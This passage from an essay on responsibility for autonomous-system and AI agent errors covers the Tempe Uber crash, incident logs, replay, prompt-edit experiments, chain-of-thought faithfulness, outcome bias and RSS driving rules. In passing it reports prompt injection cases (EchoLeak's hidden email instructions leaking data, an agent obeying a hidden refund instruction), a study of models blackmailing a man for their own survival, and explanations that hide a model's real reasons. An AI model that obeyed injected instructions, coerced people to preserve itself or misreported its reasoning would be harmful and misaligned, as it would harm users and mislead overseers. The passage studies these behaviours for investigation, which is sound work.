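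Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, deny that the gap exists. Tigard argued in 2021 that people's practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to take in new technology. Matthias's own definition gives this some support. He says that holding someone responsible can mean expecting her to explain her intentions and beliefs, or regarding her as a fit target for resentment or praise. A developer may owe the injured worker an explanation of how the robot learned to rely on the panels, even if nobody has good reason to resent her.

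In 2022, Peter Königs challenged those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. The warehouse robot with 2,000 real crossings is a good test case. If the developer tested it well, the operator supervised it properly, and the panel's maker could not have detected the flaw, then nobody deserves blame for the injury, just as nobody does when lightning brings down a well-kept tree. Matthias himself accepts such a result for a remotely driven Mars vehicle that is lost in a sandstorm. In his view, society then shares the cost, for example through taxes or insurance.

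Königs's challenge is hard to answer for rare accidents, but easier if responsibility gaps become common, because people can benefit from not knowing things. A company that keeps no logs and lets its robots learn without supervision can easily say it could not have predicted an accident. The best reply is to blame the company for keeping itself ignorant, which requires a standard for how much a developer or operator has to find out. With such a standard, many apparent gaps turn out to be ordinary carelessness earlier on. Who should pay when no one was careless is a question for liability law.

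### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber had both developed the driving system and was operating it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data.

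| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Radar detected her for the first time. |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | It predicted that she would stay where she was. |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | It again treated her as stationary. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | It alternately predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. |
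| 2.6 | A bicycle | It predicted that she would stay still, then that she would travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | It planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | It recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. |

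The safety driver took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The system did badly by the evidence standard. Its sensors had followed something across the road for more than five seconds, but each time the classification changed, the system predicted the object's path without using its earlier positions. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it was not designed to brake as hard as it could to lessen the impact.

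The car had enough room to stop. It was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and it needed about 140 feet to stop from 45 mph, even with Uber's limits on how hard it could brake and how sharply braking could build up. Uber later ran, in effect, the other version of the causal test by considering the same crossing with revised software. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told the NTSB the new version would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own claim about software it wrote after the crash, but it fits the detection record.

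Matthias's argument has little force here because the decisive failures came from rules that engineers had chosen and did not depend on any unusual experience on the road. He agrees that programmers can be held responsible for such rules.

The safety driver's phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the collision, and named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

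It also listed contributing causes. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively, and done too little about automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The investigators traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber could review recordings of its drivers but rarely did. It had disabled the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut each car's crew from two people to one. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and noted that the woman had crossed outside a crosswalk and had drugs in her blood that can impair judgment.

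Uber could have foreseen much of this. It knew that a system under development would sometimes fail and had put a person in the car for that reason, so safety depended on that person staying alert through long stretches in which nothing happened. After the crash, Uber took measures that had been within its control before. It put a second person back in its cars, began monitoring drivers' attention, and changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed.

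In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but the safety driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of pattern a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of an automated system she had little control over, while the system and its makers escape it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. It fits Tempe only partly, because the safety driver could have watched the road and nobody made her watch television. But the system didn't alert her until it was too late to act, and Uber had left her alone with a task that people are known to do badly.

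Ordinary people may divide blame in a similar way. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants read about imaginary crashes where a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worry that the public and juries will therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

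The study measures how much blame people assign, not how much anyone deserves, and reading about an invented crash is very different from sitting on a jury. But in Tempe both the driver and the software had failed, and the study's participants blamed the machine less when both were at fault. The driver's inattention did not make it more reasonable for the software to disregard where the pedestrian had been a second earlier.

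## How to tell whether an error was reasonable

The NTSB could fault the Uber car's software because the car had recorded what it detected, how it classified each object and what it planned to do. Anyone who applies the evidence standard to another system needs a similar record. Suppose the warehouse firm lets a language model plan its robot's routes. The robot crosses a panel, the panel gives way and the load injures a worker. To judge whether crossing was reasonable, an investigator has to recover five things as they stood when the model decided.

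| What she needs | Where she might find it | How it could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Prompts, sensor readings, replies from tools | If the camera had failed, the model had no picture of the bolts. |
| Memory | The context window and memory files at that moment | A maintenance notice that arrived an hour later cannot count. |
| Deadline | Time stamps, limits on time or computing power | Two seconds may excuse skipping a photograph, but five minutes would not. |
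| Options | Available tools, permissions, open routes, error messages | The model could not have chosen a blocked aisle. |
| Goals | The operator's instructions, the task, records of training | The instructions may have rewarded speed and left out injuries. |

### Logs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers and operators should keep for such an investigation. It recommends keeping logs from every component, because an agent consists of a model and the software around it. If that software had cut the maintenance notice from the prompt to save space, the model would never have received it, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote the software. The paper also recommends recording the model's exact version and settings, and the state of each tool before, during and after its use.

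Companies may not keep these records for long. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. If an injury comes to light after two months, the records needed to judge the decision may be gone, even if a court can order the company to disclose them.

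Without logs, two very different errors can look the same. EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's requests or had identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The second error would be much harder to excuse than misreading the evidence, because Copilot would have read the evidence correctly and acted against it.

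An investigator can use a complete log to confirm that the maintenance notice was in the prompt, but not that it affected the decision. A large neural network does not record which inputs affected its decision, so the investigator has to run the model again to find out.

### Replaying the decision

Some replay tools only play back a recording. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that saves every response from the model and its tools, then returns the saved response when the same request comes up in the replay. This is a good way to check that the log is complete and that the surrounding software works as recorded, but the model generates nothing new. To test the model's decision again, the investigator has to restore its state and resend the prompt. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a "black-box recorder" for agents, does not claim that such a rerun will be exact. Models that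 companies host on their own servers change over time, so running the same prompt next month may test a different model.

An unchanged model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Models normally choose each word, or piece of a word, partly at random. An engineer can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the likeliest word, but answers can still vary because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. To three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right and rounds at each step, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a user who keeps sending the same prompt may get varying answers because a server processes several users' requests together, and the size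 of the group can affect the order of addition.

Engineers can remove this variation, as LMSYS did by adapting its own serving software. Shah (2026) found in *Causal Agent Replay* that a model on a local machine replayed exactly if it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed. An operator who expects to have to explain accidents could choose such a setup in advance.

An exact replay reproduces one decision, while many reruns with fresh random choices show how typical it was. Suppose the investigator runs the robot's model 100 times from the same state. If it crosses 96 times, it consistently tends to cross, and she should look for the cause in its instructions or training. If it crosses four times, the accident was partly bad luck, but that doesn't make the choice more reasonable. The robot would have had about a 4% chance of making it at every similar panel, and the developer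 could have measured that chance before release.

Reruns can also show where in a long task the system made the decision. Shah's example is a customer service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund only carries out the decision made one step earlier. Shah's method keeps everything up to a chosen step, has the agent redo that step and continue, and counts how often the bad result recurs.

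Redoing an early, harmless step can also prevent the refund, because the agent then makes all the later choices again. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh choice still makes a clear difference. The investigator should judge the agent by the evidence it had at that step. When a failure needs two separate steps to go wrong, this method assigns full responsibility to each, so Shah divides the responsibility between them using the Shapley value, a calculation from game theory. In an artificial three-step case with a known answer, it gave 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and about zero to the third. He tested the method only on artificial cases and simulated tools. An investigator can't re-enact a real injury, and would need a good simulation of the warehouse instead.

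### Changing one piece of evidence

The investigator can test whether the maintenance notice affected the robot's decision by changing the notice and keeping everything else the same. The original notice advised vehicles to cross at walking pace. If she replaces it with a report that three panels have collapsed, and the robot still crosses at full speed in nearly every run, it was probably ignoring the notice. If changing only the color of the pallet label makes the robot stop crossing, it was relying on something irrelevant.

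Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt and looks for odd behaviour. It then tries five to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short piece of code with a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the numbers 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma misstated the range in only one of 30.

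Gemma had all the evidence it needed, and it worked through the arithmetic correctly before summarising it wrongly. When the researchers added a comment explaining what the parameters did, the error rate fell only from 87% to 73%. An inspector could fairly call this error unreasonable, because the model's summary followed a pair of names instead of the calculation it had just done.

Not every case is this clear, because an edit shows what influenced a decision but not how much influence it should have had. If the robot slows down when the notice comes from a senior engineer but not when it comes from a trainee, the investigator still has to decide whether it gave rank too much weight. An edit may also change several things at once. A notice about three collapses is longer and more alarming than the original, and either difference might affect the model.

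Tools for reading a model's internal activity cannot yet replace these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system three such tools and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's behavior. It did no better with any of them than by reading the transcript alone. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests, but in those tests researchers had deliberately trained the model to hide something. A full investigation by rerunning edited prompts cost about one to two dollars, so there is little reason to skip one after an accident that injured somebody.

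### What the model wrote about its decision

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Checking whether this reasoning makes sense would be enough for an investigator if the text were faithful, meaning that it reflected what actually produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three conditions for faithfulness. The written reasoning must determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and the model must actually use it, so that changing the reasoning would change the answer.

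A sensible explanation can leave out the main cause. Karvonen and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's fame in its reasoning. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it only four times. Fame is a good reason to choose a show, so someone reading the transcript would have had no cause to doubt the explanation.

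A hint can gradually influence a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They took 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers matching it by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they picked a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the opening sentences of that reasoning, and let it finish 100 times. The more of the old reasoning the model received, the more often it tended to reach the hinted answer. Usually no single sentence was responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, including how often the model stopped to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint.

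A model's stated reasons can also be worse than its real ones. Macar and colleagues studied four models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail a man over his affair. The models sometimes wrote sentences that look like a confession of motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers regenerated the reasoning from each sentence onwards 100 times and compared the results. Removing the sentences about survival hardly changed what the models did, while removing the sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. An investigator who believed the sentences about survival could have misidentified the cause of the behaviour.

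Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much. In another experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, models explained answers that a planted hint had changed. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B named the hint in 9% of these cases and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B in 38%. When the hint was the user's own opinion, the figures were 1% and 0%. After training on explanations, the smaller model named the multiple-choice hint in 59% of cases where it had affected the answer and 58% where it hadn't, so it had learned to mention hints but not to tell when one had influenced it.

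A reasonable-sounding justification is weak evidence that a model's decision was reasonable, because the model can also write one for an unreasonable decision. Suppose it produces such a justification after 95% of its reasonable decisions and 80% of its unreasonable ones. An investigator who initially put the chance that the decision was reasonable at 50% would raise it to only about 54% after reading the justification.

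*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A long calculation of stopping distances is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its decision than two lines explaining why a panel looked safe. Written reasoning can also show what information a model had. Before it continued its attack, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the target was real, so it had that information, whether or not writing it down affected what it did next.

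### Judging without knowing the outcome

Knowing about the injury can distort how someone judges the evidence the investigator has assembled. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of Baron and Hershey's experiment on outcome bias, used only their case of the heart operation. On the same scale from −3 to 3, participants gave the decision an average of 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

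Even the 44 participants who said that the outcome should not count gave higher ratings on average after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Participants who read about a success were also more likely to think that most people would have made the same choice. This is worrying for anyone who asks what a competent operator would have done, because knowing about the accident may affect the answer. Neither study included a group that was told nothing about the result, so the studies cannot show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

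People may rely on outcomes even more when they judge machines. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared Americans' reactions to the same actions by a human and by a machine. They concluded that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, in Scientific American, explains that condemnation of a machine grew with the perceived harm, while condemnation of a human depended on harm multiplied by intention. People therefore judge a person who causes an accident more leniently than a machine that does the same thing, because the person did not intend it.

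People sometimes judge machines less harshly than humans. Hidalgo, in *Trusting machines versus humans we must understand the difference*, reports that people rated human bias as slightly more harmful and less moral than machine bias. A later paper from his group, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), reports over 80 randomised experiments supporting the general finding. It also cites Malle and colleagues (2015), who found that people expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save four. This provides some independent support, although it concerns a deliberate choice rather than an accident.

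To apply the evidence standard to both a forklift driver and the robot, assessors have to look at the evidence each had. Judging people by their intentions is also a different standard, because a driver can mean no harm and still ignore every warning on the floor.

The most direct protection is to withhold the outcome from the assessors. Someone else removes everything after the moment of the decision from the file, and before the assessors learn the result, they record what the robot should have done. The file should be mixed with files from crossings that ended safely, because a panel that reviews only accidents can guess the outcome. Including safe crossings also gives the assessors a chance to catch reckless decisions that happened not to cause an accident.

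Blind review cannot supply evidence that nobody recorded, and knowing the outcome can bias the person who prepares the file. If she knows that two bolts were missing, she may include a blurred photograph of the gap that she would have left out if the robot had crossed safely. She should choose the contents by a fixed rule, such as including everything the robot received in the ten minutes before the decision. Assessors can also rate the decision before and after reading the model's justification, to see how much it swayed them.

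Using an AI system as the assessor is currently risky. Shah cites a benchmark on which AI judges that read transcripts of failed runs identified the faulty step only about 14% of the time. A judge may also make the same mistakes as the system it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

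### What outcomes reveal about the system

The outcome should not affect the verdict on a single decision, but it is evidence about whether the system's estimates are accurate. Suppose the robot estimated that the crossing carried a 1% risk of injury, and an engineer suspects that the true risk was 2.5%. An injury is 2.5 times as likely if the engineer is right, so one injury multiplies the odds in favour of her figure by only 2.5. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should now give hers about a 71% chance of being right, while someone who had thought the robot's figure ten times as likely as hers should still think it four times as likely.

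Many decisions together can settle the question. If the robots make *n* independent decisions, each with a risk *p* of harm, the expected number of harms is *np* and the standard deviation, the usual spread around that number, is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For 1,000 decisions rated at 1%, the expected number is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3.1, so 25 harms would be nearly five standard deviations too many. If the ratings were right, 25 or more harms would occur in about one in 24,000 such sets of decisions. Exactly 25 harms would be about 3,000 times as likely if the true risk were 2.5% as if it were 1%.

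The 25 harms discredit the ratings, but they don't make every one of the 1,000 decisions unreasonable. In the first week, the firm may have had no reason to doubt the ratings. After 400 decisions, it had good reason to doubt them because it had seen 10 harms when it expected four. A total that high would occur less than 1% of the time if the ratings were right, and a careful operator would have stopped relying on them then. To notice the excess, the firm has to count every crossing, including those nobody investigated.

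A robot can predict the right number of harms and still rate the risks badly. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 panels are sound and 10 are visibly sagging and certain to collapse. A robot that gives every panel a 1% risk of collapse will get the total exactly right while ignoring the sagging. An investigator would also have to check whether harms were more common among the crossings the robot rated as riskier.

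### When copies make the same mistake

The calculation assumed that the decisions were independent, which is doubtful if copies of one model made them all. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation ρ between the errors of two copies was about 0.70, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that they always erred together. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

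*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For ten copies this comes to about 1.4, and using up to 40 barely raised it. Mixing models from different families lowered the correlation to about 0.40. Training on people's preferences seems to be one cause of the correlation, since it rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model after that stage.

Correlation leaves the expected number of harms at 10 but makes totals far from 10 much more common. The standard deviation becomes √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)). For 1,000 decisions rated at 1%:

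| Correlation between errors | Effective number of decisions | Standard deviation | How far 25 harms lies above the expected 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.8 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 91 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 31.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 83.3 | 0.2 |

With a correlation of just 0.01, it is no longer very surprising to see 25 harms. If all the copies always err together, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 harms and a 99% chance of none. A firm could then go a long time without an accident and learn very little about how bad the first one would be.

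The correlation between robots in different warehouses is probably much lower than 0.70, because they cross different panels, while the copies in the experiment all answered the same questions. Begin and colleagues also tested only two-choice questions and models of up to 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Jo (2026) adds in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this kind of measurement depends on which models and questions researchers pick and on what they count as independent. Still, robots that share a model may all misread the same kind of notice, and a single weak shipment can reach several buildings.

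Buying models from different companies helps, though less than you might hope. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

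An investigator with 25 harms should therefore sort them by cause before she counts them. If 20 came from one shipment of panels, they show that the ratings were wrong about that shipment, and the other five may be no more than expected. But similarity between copies makes her experiments more useful. If she finds that one robot ignores maintenance notices, every robot with the same model and instructions probably does too, and the firm can correct them all before another panel gives way.

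## Safety requirements: results, conduct and limits

Unlike someone investigating a past decision, whoever writes a safety requirement has to say in advance what a system must do. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Wang said that no one can guarantee the safety of a system working under the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR), even with logic and probability theory. The claim that a machine will behave safely in the world is empirical, so strong evidence can support it but no one can prove it. Wang still thought that developers should make their systems as safe as they can, using judgements that may turn out to be wrong.

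A regulator who insisted on guaranteed safety would therefore have to ban every adaptive system or accept guarantees that nobody can honestly give. Regulators have to require something less, and Wang thinks the requirement should depend on the kind of system. In his 2019 article, he distinguishes systems whose behaviour the designers fully determine before release from systems that learn most of what they know, including moral knowledge, from their own experience after they start running. He writes that the two "cannot and should not be regulated in the same way".

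Wang doesn't say how the rules should differ, but one difference is how long a test result stays valid. An inspector who tests a robot with a fixed route in March can expect the same behaviour in June. An adaptive robot may have stopped slowing down for floor panels by then, so she has to test it again or set rules about what it may learn. Language models don't fit neatly into either of Wang's categories. Their behaviour comes mostly from experience, but they get most of that experience before release, when the developer can still test the result. A model that keeps a lasting memory of its work also needs repeated testing.

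### Three kinds of requirement

A result requirement sets a maximum rate of harm, such as one injury in 10,000 crossings. It applies the outcome standard to many decisions at once. A conduct requirement requires the system to act as a competent agent would on the same evidence, for example by photographing a panel whenever the chance of a collapse is above 0.1%. A limit forbids an action outright, such as crossing a removable panel within five metres of a person, or confines the system to certain conditions, such as operating only on dry floors.

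| Requirement | How to test it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Count harms over many decisions | The harm is too rare to count, the conditions change, or a good average hides a badly treated group |
| Conduct | Check decisions against the rule, or prove that the rule prevents the harm under stated assumptions | An assumption is false, or the rule leaves out a kind of harm |
| Limit | Try to get the system to break it, and check whether the system notices when it applies | The system does not recognise the forbidden situation, or obeying the limit causes harm |

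### Counting harms

The great advantage of a result requirement is that nobody has to predict what will go wrong. Robots that injure too many people fail, whatever the reason. But showing that a robot meets the requirement can take a lot of evidence. A robot that injures someone in exactly one crossing in 10,000, the maximum allowed, still has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 crossings without an injury. That chance falls below 5% only after about 30,000 crossings, so a firm needs roughly that many without an injury before it can say with 95% confidence that the robot's injury rate is below the maximum.

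For cars the numbers are much larger. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the rate for human drivers at about one fatal accident per million hours. At 30 miles an hour, a company would have to drive more than 30 million miles to show that its cars match that rate. The researchers, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, thought the public would want machines a thousand times safer, which raises the figure to 30 billion miles. For 95% confidence, the company would need about three times as many miles, all without a fatal accident. If it then changed the planning software, it would have to start again.

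A company could count something more frequent, such as the times a safety driver has to take over. But it could keep that number low by driving on empty roads, and near misses may be a poor guide to the rare, difficult cases that kill people. Simulation is cheaper than driving, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can predict one driving program's accidents correctly and still be wrong about the next program's. The new program may do something odd that confuses human drivers, and simulated drivers may not react the same way.

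Rare hazards can remain a problem even after extensive testing. Suppose 10,000 different hazards each occur in one trip in a million, so that together they affect about 1% of trips. In 100,000 test trips, a developer would encounter only about 950 of them. If she fixed all of those, the cars would still encounter a hazard on about 0.9% of trips. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, call this a heavy-tailed distribution and warn that a substantial risk may remain after release, however carefully the developer has listed the hazards.

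Total harm can also fall while harm to one group rises. The usual result requirement for automated cars is a positive risk balance, which *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* defines as a risk no worse than that of human-driven vehicles. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people died each year before, including 10 pedestrians, 50 would die each year with the technology, including 20 pedestrians. The technology would easily meet the requirement, but pedestrians would have good reason to object.

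One answer is to require good results in each setting as well as overall. *Ten Times Safer*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, proposes that automated cars should be about ten times safer than human drivers overall, and no worse than them in any single set of operating conditions. A company could then no longer offset a bad record in a particular neighbourhood with a good one on quiet roads. However, it would have to collect enough evidence for every neighbourhood, when collecting enough for the overall figure was already hard.

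### A conduct rule for following another car

Because counting accidents takes so long, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a conduct requirement called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It expresses mathematically the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. RSS is based on five rules of ordinary driving. A car should not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It should not insist on its right of way, and it should be driven carefully where visibility is limited. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must.

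The rule about hitting cars from behind becomes a minimum following distance:

*d* = max{0, *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)}

The rear car's speed is *v* and the front car's speed is *u*. The response time *ρ* is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*.

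Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². In the worst case the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up:

- While it responds, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.125 m to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m.

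The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m, or about 40.4 m.

When the gap falls below the safe distance, perhaps because another car has slowed down, the rear car has to respond properly. It may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, and then it must brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way never runs into the car in front. Each proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe or the car has stopped, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. They also extend the approach to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and conclude that there would be no accidents if all road users kept to the rules and the assumptions.

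Other researchers have used a computer to check the rule for following another car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses the rule in a form that KeYmaera X, a theorem-proving program, can handle, and proves that cars obeying it do not collide along the direction of travel. The paper then turns the verified model into Python code, so that engineers can run simulated cars and measure how closely they agree with the model. This is much quicker than driving 30 billion test miles, but it tests only the rule. Engineers still have to find out whether a real car obeys the rule and whether the road matches the rule's assumptions.

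The assumptions also include a judgement about what drivers may expect of one another. The front car's maximum braking rate is unknown to the rear car. If the rear car allowed for unlimited braking, it would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the distance in the example would rise from 40.4 m to 65.4 m. Traffic could not flow normally if every car did this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulation to set these values, with different ones for wet or icy roads if necessary. A regulator who chooses 8 m/s² for *B* is deciding that a driver need not allow for a car ahead that brakes harder.

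### Ice, and other broken assumptions

Suppose the rear car keeps exactly 40.4 m behind the front car on a dry road. The front car brakes hard, and the rear car responds properly but runs onto a patch of ice that its sensors could not detect. On the ice it can brake at only 1 m/s², which would have required a gap of about 206 m. It hits the stationary front car at about 18 m/s, or 65 km/h.

The crash doesn't disprove the theorem, because the proof assumed that the rear car could brake at 4 m/s² or more. This is Wang's point about proofs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved something about cars that meet certain assumptions, but only observation can show whether a particular car on a particular road meets them. If the weather was mild and nothing suggested ice, the car acted well given its evidence and is not to blame for the crash, insofar as a car can be blamed for anything.

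The verdict changes if the air was close to freezing and the car was approaching a bridge, where ice forms early. The car then had evidence that its usual braking figure might be wrong, so keeping 40.4 m was no longer reasonable, even though that distance still satisfied the formula with dry-road values. An inspector who checks only the distance would miss this error, so she also has to check how the car chose the formula's inputs.

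Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined these assumptions in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel, which was using RSS in its test vehicles at the time, funded the work. Besides ice, they mention worn or overheated brakes, a boulder that stops the front car faster than any brakes could, and a spill of slime eels across the road. They calculated safe following distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or better and the front car at up to 1 g (about 9.8 m/s²), the rear car needs 40.5 m. If the rear car can brake at only 0.05 g because it is on ice, it needs about 695 m. A car that always kept the longer distance would be very safe from this kind of crash, but other drivers would find it intolerable in summer.

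Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula doesn't cover. Suppose the braking limits in the earlier example are swapped, so that the rear car can slow down at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s². The formula now gives a distance of zero, because the rear car would stop first. But the rear car is still speeding up when the front car begins to brake, and it needs a gap of about 1.9 m to avoid hitting the front car before it stops. The original proof was sound under its assumption that the front car had the higher braking limit, but programming the formula into a car with excellent brakes could have caused a crash. They give a corrected formula that also accounts for the gap during braking.

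The researchers propose handling ice by dividing the car's working conditions into many small sets, such as "dry, flat motorway at about 55 mph" or "possible ice on a hill". Engineers can prove a safe distance for each set separately. The car estimates which set it is in, using the temperature, a map or a warning from another vehicle, and moves to a more cautious one when the evidence changes. It might slow down before a bridge on a cold day without having seen any ice. Each set limits where a proof applies, and choosing the right set is a matter of conduct. The researchers acknowledge that the car can still choose wrongly, but this division lets engineers distinguish that mistake from an error in the rule.

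### Crashes without blame

A more general criticism is that a rule about responsibility is the wrong tool for preventing harm. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman observes that vehicles can behave unsafely without attracting blame, for example by braking suddenly for no reason. He also thinks blame does little to improve an unsafe system. Courts use it mainly to decide who pays, and a manufacturer whose insurer covers the losses may have little reason to change anything.

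Koopman and Widen add harms that don't involve a collision. For example, a robotaxi that can't determine how to proceed may stop in its lane and block a fire engine. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody showed conclusively that any of these incidents had injured a person, but firefighters who have to deal with a stranded car have less time for the fire. Under Koopman and Widen's proposed definitions, a loss includes this sort of harm to others, and "Allocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred."

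Koopman and Widen want engineers to treat safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy throughout its working life. An acceptable level of risk is usually one of these, but others may protect particular groups or enforce the law. For example, even if a study found that cars which roll slowly through clear junctions have fewer rear-end collisions than cars which stop, Koopman and Widen expect that people would still consider it unacceptable to program a car to ignore stop signs.

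Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. When a car on a motorway has others close on every side, one of them may swerve into it whatever it does. The car can avoid such positions only by not driving, so a requirement never to be in a crash would rule out driving. RSS also requires more than avoiding blame. A car must make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes and prevent an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

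That is a good defence of RSS as a rule for choosing what to do next, but a weaker one of RSS as a complete safety requirement. If a car crashes on a stretch of road without being at fault, others will probably crash there too until somebody changes the road or the cars. A regulator could use both ideas by making RSS's following distance one of Koopman and Widen's constraints, alongside duties to investigate every crash and to keep out of the way of fire engines.

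### The careful and competent driver

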